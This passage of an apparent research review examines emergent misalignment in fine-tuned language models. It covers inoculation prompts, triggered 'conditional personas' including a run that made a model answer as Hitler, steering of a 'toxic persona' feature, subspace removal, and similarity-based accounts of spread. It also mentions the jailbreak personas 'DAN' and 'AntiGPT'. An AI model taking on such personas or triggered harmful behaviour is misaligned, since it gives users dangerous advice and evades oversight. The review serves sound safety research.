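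Neither explanation fully accounts for another finding. After inoculation, the models that Tan and colleagues had trained on insecure code were no longer broadly misaligned, but they still wrote insecure code without the instruction. If the instruction had fully explained the flaws, a benign assistant should have gone back to writing secure code. Less training pressure should have weakened the narrow habit too. Tan and colleagues suggest that the habit survived because their instruction described malice in general rather than the coding flaw.

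Earlier training can affect what an instruction means to a model. Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers written in capitals. With "You are Bob" in the training prompts, the model learned to use capitals but not Spanish, almost as if the prompt had mentioned Spanish directly. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. So a speaker's name can stand in for a description of the speaker's habits, but not reliably.

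### When the reason returns

Inoculation is useful, and Anthropic has used it to train its production models, but it often leaves the unwanted behaviour available in contexts that resemble the training prompts. Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational code the standard questions inside a message about preparing class materials. Misaligned answers rose from almost none to 7.1%, even though the message said that the answer would not intentionally contain errors. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same message. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with 0.3% of answers misaligned.

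A second experiment mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner. The 90 questions and the test questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. The inoculating instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

| Training and test | Model gives its name as Hitler | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
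| Trained without the instruction, tested without it | 31% | 11% |
| Trained with the instruction, tested without it | Almost never | 6% |
| Trained with the instruction, tested with it | Nearly 100% | 13% |

The results exclude one of ten training runs, in which inoculation failed. In some runs, the model also answered as Hitler when prompted with "When roleplaying, be funny!" or "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Answering as Hitler violates the second instruction, so the model was probably responding to the words that instruction shared with the training prompt, not to its meaning.

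The speaker account can explain some of this. In the calculation above, a malicious speaker was still slightly more likely than a benign one to write a requested flaw (0.95 versus 0.9). One example barely matters, but a hundred would raise the probability of malice from 2% to 82% if the learner treated each as separate evidence. A request removes the evidence completely only if a benign speaker would comply as readily as a malicious one. However, any remaining evidence of malice should also affect answers to ordinary questions, and the educational GPT-4.1 models answered those well.

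Dubiński and colleagues instead suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. This is plausible, but it weakens the original explanation. If asking for insecure code makes the code innocent, training should not have created a malicious persona for the classroom message to bring back. The difficulty is clearer in a third experiment, where GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that also told it to be truthful and helpful about everything else. Even with that instruction present at test time, 21.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself.

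### Features that resemble characters

If fine-tuning selects an existing persona, the network's activations should contain traces of it before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues looked for these traces in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on activations from pre-training text, so its features reflected what the model had represented before it became an assistant.

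They compared GPT-4o's activations on 44 test questions before and after it learned to give bad advice. Of 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They then tested whether these features influenced behaviour by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction v to the activations h as the model produces text:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. Ten features stood out because strengthening them made the original GPT-4o misaligned and weakening them made the fine-tuned models behave better. Wang and colleagues called the most effective one the "toxic persona" feature. Marks and colleagues point out that it is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents.

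Some reasoning models named a character in their written reasoning after reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers. A version of OpenAI's o3-mini referred to a "bad boy" persona, and others mentioned "AntiGPT" or "DAN", a persona that users invented to get around safety rules. Reinforcement learning provides no example of how a malicious speaker would write, so Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. A few hundred good examples also reversed the misalignment on their tests, which fits better with a model switching between existing characters than with one slowly building a new character.

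This evidence shows that the features influence misaligned behaviour, but it does less to explain why training on bad advice strengthens them. The persona explanation would be stronger if researchers could find the relevant activations without looking at a misaligned model, then change the result of training by removing them.

### Removing the subspace during training

Nadaf attempted this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read each of many responses twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical both times, any difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. These differences gave four main directions for each of four subject areas, including code and sports. Each set of four spans a subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activations.

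The subspaces from different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. About 82% of what they shared lay outside a similar subspace for writing style, so tone alone doesn't explain the overlap. Before anyone trained the model to give bad advice, then, it already had a representation of reckless speakers that was partly independent of the subject. But the model had already been post-trained, so the result doesn't show that the representation came from pre-training.

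To remove a subspace, we subtract the part of the activations that lies along each of its directions. If u₁ to u_k are perpendicular directions of length one, the new activations are

h′ = h − (h · u₁)u₁ − … − (h · u_k)u_k

In two dimensions, for example, removing the horizontal direction from the vector (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Nadaf applied this kind of removal at every step while fine-tuning the model on bad advice.

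| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same fine-tuning with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Same fine-tuning with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

Together, these results are good evidence that the subspace matters. The random control makes it unlikely that just any interference with the activations would have prevented misalignment. The last row shows that the persona directions can produce misalignment in a model that was not trained on bad examples.

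But removing the subspace also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was trained on. Its score for following its training in the original subject fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The experiment therefore didn't produce a model that had learned the narrow behaviour without the broad one. The model may have been unable to represent a bad adviser at all, and so unable to learn either behaviour. Nadaf notes that both outcomes come from the same kind of alignment score, so they aren't independent measurements.

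Removing the subspace after training eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The subspace may matter more for learning the behaviour than for expressing it, or the fine-tuned model may have other ways of producing it.

Nadaf also ran the experiment of spreading a fixed amount of bad data over several subjects, which should strengthen the broad effect if the speaker account is right. The model trained on four subjects did shift further towards misaligned answers than a combination of four separately trained models. But the extra shift was only about a tenth of the total, below the threshold Nadaf had set in advance, and it reversed when the measure also counted changes in the probability of good answers. When answers were judged, the four-subject model was misaligned 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for the single-subject models, but this difference could easily be due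 to chance. Overall, the results weakly support the speaker account.

### Villains on the web

The persona account implies that a model learned its bad characters from earlier text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what kind of text. They fine-tuned four open models on harmful medical, legal or security advice and used sparse autoencoders to find features that became more active. Many of these features related to sarcasm, manipulation or attempts to get around safety rules, while features for refusing requests and for being an assistant became less active.

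When Gemma 3 27B was steered with a single feature, up to 62% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. About a fifth of the selected features caused misalignment, while randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never did.

They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the effective features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. This shows what the features respond to, but it doesn't establish where they came from, because a document that activates a feature need not have helped to create it. The documents also came from an open collection of web text, used as a substitute because the companies behind the models haven't published their training data.

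The team turned human-written documents into answers to matching questions and fine-tuned three models on them. At most 4.6% of the models' answers were misaligned, but many were incoherent. A language model also wrote new questions and answers, using the same documents only as inspiration. Fine-tuning on these produced misalignment rates of up to about 10%, with few incoherent answers. For Gemma 3 27B, new pairs inspired by random documents produced a rate of only 4.0%, so the documents' content mattered as well as how the answers were written.

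Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role rather than creating a new one. A harmful answer in an assistant's usual style is much stronger evidence of how an assistant behaves than a villain's blog post is. But the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a simpler one, that the effect depends on the data's format or some other property of text written by language models.

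*Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models only on third-person stories about human characters. These stories give no direct evidence about the Assistant, but the Assistant still took on some of the characters' habits. For instance, if helpful and friendly characters talked about crows in certain situations, the Assistant could start to do so too. A strict reading of the persona model doesn't predict this, because a story about someone else shouldn't change our estimate of what the Assistant is like.

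An overhypothesis could explain this: the model may learn which traits go together, as well as which character it should play. Someone who reads many stories in which friendly people talk about crows may conclude that friendly people generally do, and so expect the Assistant, which is friendly, to do the same. This would also help to explain why documents about villains had so little effect, since a villain's habits are weak evidence about those of a helpful assistant.

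### Misalignment that doesn't follow intent

Nadaf's attempt to reproduce the educational control is the most direct challenge to the speaker account. Qwen models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the educational version. Each model gave 400 answers, so the insecure-code models gave 7 to 21 misaligned answers each and the educational models gave 18 to 32. If the educational request had explained away the flaws, the models trained on that version should have given fewer misaligned answers than the others.

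A defender can reply that the effect was too weak in this model for the judge to measure. The first update to the weights did push harder towards misaligned answers with the insecure code in 69% of 75 groups of test questions. But the difference was only about 7% of the push that both data sets shared, and ordinary chat data produced a similar shared push. So the intent behind the code affected the first update, but most of the update had nothing to do with intent. Nadaf accepts that the accumulation account, in which broad changes are a side effect of optimization, may explain this shared part.

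Defenders could also say that a model has to be fairly capable to understand why a request makes flawed code innocent. After training on the educational set, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, while the much smaller Qwen model did give misaligned answers. But these models come from different companies and were trained with different methods. The reply would be more convincing if several sizes of one model family were trained on both data sets and the difference in misaligned answers between the data sets grew with model size.

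A second objection is that models can become misaligned after training on data that shows no harmful intent. The clearest case is the harmless preference data in *Position*. Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time after fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic tastes and 4.52% of the time after fine-tuning on scatological themes. Another team had found a rate of 4.01% after training on insecure code, the data that made emergent misalignment famous, so harmless but odd data can have about as much effect.

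Tan and colleagues found that training on unpopular preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, caused misalignment in GPT-4.1 as well. They propose that the model "perceives" malign intent in such answers, perhaps as it would in answers from someone trying to annoy people. Two of their results support this explanation. Training on popular preferences didn't cause misalignment, so the topic and format weren't responsible. The instruction about being a malicious, evil assistant also reduced the misalignment, as expected if it gave the model another reason for the odd answers.

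That reply is reasonable, but it makes the account almost impossible to refute. If a taste for bad recorder music counts as evidence of malice, it's hard to think of unusual data that wouldn't. A better test would compare two instructions. If the model takes odd tastes as a sign of malice, "You are a malicious assistant" should prevent more misalignment than "You are an eccentric assistant with unusual tastes". If the second instruction works as well or better, the model is more likely to be responding to oddness.

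The size of the effect is a stronger defence of the speaker account. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on good and harmful advice and tested it with the same eight questions and judge model.

| Fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Good medical, legal or security advice | 0.0–0.4% |
| Harmless scatological themes | 4.5% |
| Unpopular aesthetic preferences | 5.9% |
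| Harmful medical, legal or security advice | 22.9–27.1% |

The two teams used different training settings and scored the answers slightly differently, so the comparison is rough. The low rates are also uncertain. *Position* scored the same answers about aesthetic preferences with two different judges and got 3.7% and 8.0%. But training on harmful advice caused roughly four to six times as much misalignment as training on harmless oddities, and the choice of judge can't explain a gap that large. Whatever causes misalignment after harmless training probably accounts for only a minority of the misalignment after training on harmful advice.

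Even this comparison doesn't isolate intent. An assistant that usually gives good advice would assign the good advice the highest probability of these data sets, and perhaps the harmful advice the lowest. Less probable data cause larger changes to the weights, which could do more damage to the model's usual behaviour whatever the data imply about the speaker. Researchers could separate the two explanations by choosing harmless and harmful answers that are equally improbable before training. They could also look at the kind of misbehaviour that follows, which a single alignment score can hide. A model that had inferred a malicious speaker should recommend harm and seek control, while one that had inferred an eccentric speaker should mostly behave strangely.

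## Does trained behaviour spread to whatever resembles the training data?

If fine-tuning gave a model a malicious character, we would expect the malice to show in most conversations. Yet models trained on bad advice answer some unrelated questions badly and others well. The similarity account has a ready explanation: the behaviour spreads furthest to prompts that the model already represented much like its training prompts. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this on 12 combinations of model and training data. (They are not the team behind the cheese experiment.)

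### Measuring distance inside a model

The team took each model as it was before the harmful fine-tuning, ran it on the training prompts, and recorded its activations in one layer at the last token of each prompt. The average of these activations, c, is the centre of the training data. For a test prompt with activations h, the distance from the centre is

distance = 1 − (h · c) / (|h| × |c|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between h and c, so it depends only on their directions. If c is (3, 4), a prompt at (4, 3) has a distance of 0.04. A prompt at (4, −3), which is at right angles to c, has a distance of 1.

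The test prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The team first filtered out prompts that hardly allow a harmful answer. They gave 2,000 prompts to a small model instructed to be evil and kept the 822 whose answers a judge model scored above 50 out of 100 for harmfulness. They then fine-tuned six models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and had the judge score each model's answers.

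To compare distance with harmfulness, they sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and averaged the scores in each group. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across the 12 settings, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance from the training data increased. Before the harmful fine-tuning it was only −0.07, so the models hadn't already been answering the nearer prompts much worse. The −0.73 comes from the best layer in each model, but many other layers gave similar results.

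Grouping the prompts makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts, because averaging removes most of the variation that distance doesn't explain. If the relationship is roughly linear, a correlation of about −0.22 across individual prompts would be enough to produce the group figures. Distance therefore predicts well which sets of prompts will get harmful answers, but it is probably a weak predictor for any one prompt.

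### Some questions leave more room for harm

A model has fewer ways to answer harmfully when asked to translate a sentence than when asked for advice. Li and colleagues found that open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the three sets of bad advice, so open-endedness could explain part of the correlation between closeness and harmfulness there. They found no such pattern for insecure code, but distance still predicted harmfulness.

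In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had a judge model rate how easily someone could give a coherent but harmful reply to each prompt, without seeing any answers. Models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more misaligned answers to the prompts with higher ratings.

Some of the unevenness therefore depends on the questions themselves, and a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded two Qwen models' activations on up to 1,414 test questions and used them to predict how harmless each answer would be after fine-tuning. The predictions explained 22% to 52% of the variation among questions. The predictions used no measure of distance from the training data, although the team fitted a separate predictor for each fine-tuned model.

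However, the questions alone don't determine the outcome. Zhang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning one model on different harmful data sets would otherwise give almost the same pattern of scores each time, and it didn't. They also found that test prompts whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts changed in more similar ways during fine-tuning. This supports the similarity account more directly than the predictions do.

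### Task matters more than topic

Two prompts can be alike in subject, task or format. Askin and colleagues separated the effects of subject and task by creating harmful data for every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They fine-tuned a model on each combination and tested each model on all twelve. Misalignment usually spread more to other subjects with the same task than to other tasks with the same subject. By this measure, a model trained on bad medical advice is more likely to give bad advice about car brakes than to summarize a medical article badly.

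The format of the training data also affects misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote the bad medical advice as programming exercises, so that a false claim about who can donate blood became a function that calculated eligibility. They also rewrote unpopular aesthetic tastes as programming exercises, and insecure code as programming advice. Changing the format cut misalignment by 52.5% on average, and the advice format caused more misalignment than the code format. The similarity account predicts this, because the test questions are conversational and resemble requests for advice more than unfinished programs.

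The speaker account can also explain part of the result. Someone who says in conversation that they love out-of-tune recorder solos is telling us about themselves, while a programmer who writes a function that returns the same sentence may only be completing an exercise. The rewriting therefore changed both how much the answers revealed about the speaker and how closely the prompts resembled the test questions. To separate these two effects, researchers could keep the advice as it is and rewrite the test questions as programming exercises.

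### Good advice in the wrong place

The speaker account does not explain as easily why harmless training data can cause harm in a similar setting. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on answers that were appropriate in their original context. One set advised researchers to keep their data so that others could check it. They then asked the models similar questions in settings where the same behaviour would be wrong, for example what an app should do with its users' private data.

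| Subject of the training answers | Subject of the test questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' private data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Dangerous acts by animals or soldiers | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The behaviour mostly stayed within each pair of subjects. On the eight standard questions about emergent misalignment, no model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time. Sound advice about breeding cattle isn't evidence that the speaker is prejudiced, so these results can't be explained by the model inferring the speaker's character. A model would behave this way if it had learned to choose by sex whenever a question offers that choice.

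Before fine-tuning, a test question and a training question produced almost as similar activations in the models as two training questions did. To check whether this similarity caused the spread, Bakman and colleagues reduced it during fine-tuning by subtracting a multiple of the average activations for the test questions from the activations for the training questions. Misalignment fell substantially in most cases. The models still learned the training answers, but less well. Their loss fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 in ordinary fine-tuning. This weaker learning may explain some of the drop in misalignment.

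The team wrote its test questions to resemble the training questions, so the resulting rates don't tell us how often this happens in practice. In a more natural test, the team picked 391 questions that required the model to choose among options, such as which vehicles to avoid if we don't want a flat tyre, from an existing training set. Models trained on these were more willing to choose among groups of job applicants by age, disability or religion than models trained on 391 random questions from the same set.

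### A cure that depended on length

Good examples seem to work differently against the two kinds of spread. When harmless data had caused the problem, as few as 50 good answers about private data removed it, but up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help. The similarity account predicts this. When harmful advice had caused it, Askin and colleagues could usually remove the problem with good answers on almost any subject and task, which would make sense if harmful advice teaches a more general rule.

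But retraining on good answers can look more effective than it is if they differ in length from the bad ones. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment dropped sharply after only 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further training on risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

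The model may have come to associate risky advice with short answers. Training on long, safe answers would then have changed its usual length without changing the advice it gave when it answered briefly. Researchers could test this by asking the recovered model for short answers. Rao and colleagues used one model and mostly financial data, so we can't assume that length explains other apparent cures. But researchers should match the lengths of the good and bad answers before they report a cure.

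### One direction or several?

If every harmful data set taught a model the same malicious character, fine-tuning on any of them should produce similar changes inside the model. Anna Soligo and colleagues seemed to find this in a 2025 study. They calculated a "misalignment direction" for each fine-tuned model by subtracting its average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. The cosine between directions from different data sets was mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

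Li and colleagues repeated the calculation with a wider range of data.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
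| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

Conversational data sets gave similar directions even when their topics had little in common, but directions from conversational data and code were often unrelated. Bakman and colleagues also found that the directions from their three harmless data sets were nearly unrelated.

Two models' misalignment directions can have a low cosine even if the models are misaligned for the same reason, because each direction reflects every average difference between a model's good and bad answers, including their style and subject matter. So Li and colleagues also tested whether the directions were interchangeable. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. When they removed its own misalignment direction from its activations, the rate fell to 1.3%. When they instead removed the direction from the insecure-code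 model, the rate rose to 15.3%. This is good evidence that the insecure-code direction doesn't control misalignment in every model. The increase is harder to explain, because removing an unrelated direction should have changed little. Removing a random direction for comparison would show whether the rate rises regardless of which direction is removed.

Evidence for a shared mechanism comes mainly from models trained on advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* examined attention heads, the transformer components that carry information from one part of a text to another. For each of three models, trained on medical, financial and sports advice, it ranked 368 heads by how far they moved the activations in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If the top fives were random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be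 less than one in a thousand.

Restoring each model's top five heads to their original behaviour reduced misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% after medical training, from 50.7% to 12.5% after financial training, and from 41.7% to 11.1% after sports training. Restoring random heads from the same layers had little effect on average. The test used only nine prompts, but the reductions are large. All three data sets consist of advice, so the results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. But Nadaf's persona subspace covered both code and advice before any fine-tuning, so a model may have a general representation of reckless speakers that only some data sets activate.

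### Does distance rule out a speaker?

Li and colleagues see their results as evidence against the idea that the model acquires an evil persona. To test that idea, they gave the original models such a persona without training them, either by telling them to be evil or by showing them eight evil answers. They then repeated the distance measurement on all 2,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The table shows the correlation between distance and harmfulness.

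| | Qwen3.5 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Olmo | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 |
| Told to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | 0.69 |
| Shown eight evil answers | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Fine-tuned models were consistently more harmful on prompts closer to the training data, while prompted models showed no consistent trend. The average correlation for the models told to be evil was −0.08, but it varied widely between models. In Olmo, the instruction produced almost the same correlation as fine-tuning, while in Gemma it produced a strong correlation in the opposite direction.

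These results are evidence against a wholesale change of character, in which the model is equally villainous in every conversation. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that the model infers what kind of speaker produced the training data. An instruction to be evil applies to the whole conversation, whereas a fine-tuning set shows how someone behaves in one kind of situation. A model could reasonably infer that this person writes bad code and gives bad technical advice, but remain unsure how they would talk about poetry. Its confidence would then decline as prompts became less like the training data, even though it was reasoning about a speaker. This is close to the "conditional personas" that Dubiński and colleagues suggest.

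The distance measure also leaves out the training answers. If we fine-tune one copy of a model on good medical answers and another on bad answers to the same questions, the centre of the training prompts is identical, so every test prompt is the same distance from it for both copies. Yet in the experiments by Vetter and colleagues, training on harmful advice caused broad misalignment, while training on good advice caused almost none. Distance may help us predict where a behaviour will spread, but we also need the answers to predict which behaviour it will be. A model could get from those answers to a more general trait by inferring what kind of speaker would give them.

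A fairer test would vary the distance and the apparent intent separately. Researchers could train one model on insecure code with an innocent reason and another on insecure code without one, then choose test prompts that are equally far from both data sets. If only distance matters, the two models should be equally harmful on those prompts. The earlier experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 suggest they would differ, although Nadaf's smaller model didn't show the expected difference.

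### The same rate, different behaviour

A single harmfulness score can also hide what has spread. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets and measured eight behaviours in the resulting 104 models. The behaviours included deception, discrimination, flattering agreement with users and help with dangerous weapons. They excluded test items from each model's training domain, and expressed each change as a share of the possible increase:

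change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If deception rises from 60% to 72%, for example, the change is 0.12/0.40, or 0.3.

The usual score on the eight standard questions correlated strongly (0.84) with the overall amount of change, but was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Testing the same model on different samples of questions typically produced a largest difference of only 0.07. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 0% on the standard questions, but discrimination had increased by 0.18.

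A single shared villain persona would be unlikely to produce such different profiles. Several different bad personas could produce them, and so could behaviours that each spread to their own set of similar prompts. The team trained each combination of model and data only once, so some of the differences may come from the random seed. Comparing profiles across several seeds would show how much of the difference depends on the data.

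### How changing one answer changes another

Training on one prompt could change a model's output on similar prompts because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose a two-weight network like the one used earlier starts with both weights equal to 1, so it gives 4 for the input (3, 1). We fine-tune it to give 14 for that input, and gradient descent adds 3 to the first weight and 1 to the second, in proportion to the inputs. The new weights, 4 and 2, also change the outputs for inputs that weren't in the training set.

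| Input | Output before | Output after | Change | Straight-line distance from (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), the training example | 4 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 8 | 5 | 2.2 |
| (1, −3) | −2 | −2 | 0 | 4.5 |
| (9, 3) | 12 | 42 | 30 | 6.3 |

If fine-tuning changes the output for input a by r, the output for input b changes by

r × (a · b) / (a · a)

The change is zero only when b is at right angles to a. The input furthest from the training example changes most here, because it points in the same direction and is three times as long.

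In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues extend this reasoning to larger networks by comparing gradients instead of inputs. An input's gradient describes how much its output would change if we adjusted each weight slightly. Fine-tuning on one example moves the weights along that example's gradient, which changes the output for any other input whose gradient isn't at right angles to it.

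Their main theorem applies when the loss is the squared error, the examples are few compared with the weights, and the weights move so little that the gradients stay nearly constant. It sets a minimum for the spillover, which they define as half the average squared change in the outputs on some set of evaluation inputs:

spillover ≥ C × (γ × R / σ)²

R is the size of the errors that fine-tuning has to correct, σ is the greatest sensitivity of the training outputs to the weights, and C is a constant. The overlap, γ, measures how strongly the evaluation outputs respond when the weights move in the directions available to fine-tuning. To be safe, the team calculates γ for whichever of those directions affects the evaluation outputs least.

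In the example above, suppose half the evaluation inputs are (1, 2) and half are (1, −3). Their outputs change by 5 and 0, so the mean squared change is 12.5 and the spillover is half of that, 6.25. If every evaluation input were at right angles to the training example, as (1, −3) is, the overlap and the spillover would be zero.

The theorem implies that keeping the weights close to their starting values isn't enough to prevent spillover. A model has to move its weights by some minimum amount to fit the new examples, and if the overlap is large, that movement also changes its other outputs. When Awasthi and colleagues penalized weight movement in a small transformer, the weights moved less, but substantial spillover remained.

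They also report that straight-line distance between inputs failed to predict spillover. They increased that distance by scaling up the evaluation inputs, much as (9, 3) scales up (3, 1). Such scaling does not change a cosine, so the result may not contradict Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in Gemma after insecure-code training, where straight-line distance mostly tracked the length of the activations and gave a correlation with the wrong sign. One reason to expect activations to be informative about gradients is that the gradient for the weights in a model's last layer depends directly on the activations that enter it, so prompts with similar activations push those weights in similar directions.

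The theorem doesn't yet explain emergent misalignment. Language models don't usually train on squared error, and the guaranteed minimum spillover shrinks as examples are added, while fine-tuning sets often contain thousands. Awasthi and colleagues tested the theorem only on small networks with artificial data. Spillover also includes any change in the outputs, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether a model will give dangerous advice about brakes or just word its usual advice differently.

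A single distance also discards much of the information in a model's activations. When Li and colleagues paraphrased the eight standard questions or added random tokens to the end of them, harmfulness sometimes changed greatly. Distance from the training data barely predicted these changes, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.07. They also fitted a direction in the original model's activations to the fine-tuned model's harmfulness on the 822 prompts. This direction predicted harmfulness better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75, but fitting it requires a model that has already had the harmful training.

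### What made the similarity space?

Under Shepard's law, generalization also declines with distance, and the decline is exponential. Li and colleagues reported a rank correlation, which measures how consistently harmfulness declined with distance but can't show whether the decline was exponential. Shepard also derived his distances from people's and animals' responses to the stimuli, whereas Li and colleagues measured theirs from activations recorded before the harmful training, so the spread of the behaviour couldn't have affected which prompts they counted as similar.

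Much of a language model's similarity space probably comes from pre-training. Zhang and colleagues predicted harmlessness about as well from a pre-trained model's activations as from those of the assistant built from it, so the information they used was present before assistant training.

Askin and colleagues changed the pre-training itself, using a small network and an artificial language. Each task required the network to repeat some of the items in a sequence, and had two acceptable answers, such as the first item or the last. They varied how often the alternative answer appeared in pre-training, then taught the network to prefer the standard answer. Next, they fine-tuned it to give the alternative answer for one task in one domain, and measured how often it started to give that answer for the same task in other domains.

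For the hardest task, the spread rose from about 7% to 15% as the alternative answer's share of pre-training rose from 32.5% to 100%. For the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%. In a separate experiment with six tasks, the alternative answer also spread further for tasks that the network had learned well. Askin and colleagues suggest that a network may use the same internal steps for a well-learned task in every domain, so changing them in one domain changes them in all. If so, which prompts count as similar for the network depends partly on how much it has practised the task.

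The first result also resembles entrenchment, since a behaviour spread further if the network had used it more often before. But the fine-tuning may only have revived that earlier behaviour, without changing which prompts the network treated as similar. To distinguish the two, researchers could leave the alternative answer out of pre-training and vary only how often the domains appear together.

If earlier training creates the similarity space, the similarity account partly describes a learned prior. The space may also include what the model has learned about speakers. Li and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the prompt, so those activations probably reflect the kind of answer the model is about to give, and perhaps the kind of person who would give it. Two requests for advice may be close together in the space partly because the same sort of person usually answers both.

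## When does a model learn only the literal lesson?

Models trained on bad advice generalized surprisingly far. In other experiments, models generalize less than a person would from the same examples. Some of these models were fine-tuned, while others learned from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights (in-context learning). This difference matters because a model can easily draw a conclusion from a fact in its prompt but fail to draw it after training on that fact.

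### One number in a prompt

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave Tenenbaum's number game to o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They used 255 sets of one to four example numbers, asked about every number from 1 to 100, and averaged ten yes-or-no answers to each question. They compared the results with published human answers. After one example, people accepted some nearby numbers and some that shared a mathematical property with it, while the model mostly accepted only the example itself. After three examples, both people and the model relied mainly on rules.

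The team then fitted Tenenbaum's Bayesian model to both sets of answers. The best-fitting rule bias, which is the share of the prior given to mathematical rules instead of intervals, was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini. But the Bayesian model described o1-mini poorly. Its distance from o1-mini's answers was 0.49, compared with 0.30 for people's, where 0 means identical answers. A version that ignores priors and picks the hypothesis with the highest likelihood came closest to o1-mini, at 0.42, and was the worst for people, at 0.66.

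Maximum likelihood explains the literal answers. Given only the number 15, an interval containing just 15 assigns the example a probability of 1, while "multiples of five" assigns it 1/20, so the literal hypothesis has the higher likelihood. Given 15 and 70, the smallest interval that fits has 56 members, so "multiples of five", with 20, has the higher likelihood. Xu and Tenenbaum had warned of this problem, which only a suitable prior prevents.

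The human data are also less favourable to the size principle than Tenenbaum's were. When rules and intervals were weighted equally, a version of the model without the principle came slightly closer to people's answers than the full model did (0.33 versus 0.36).

By late 2026, o1-mini is an old model, as are GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B, which the team also tried and which generalized less systematically. The results are therefore a poor guide to current models. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026), a transformer trained to imitate Tenenbaum's model usually made very similar predictions, so the transformer architecture is not the obstacle.

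### The same grammar, learned in two ways

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave 18 open models strings from artificial languages, either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt. A grammar with random choices generated the strings, so no model could have encountered the language before. The score measures how reliably a model gave new valid strings a higher probability than strings with one token added, removed or replaced, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

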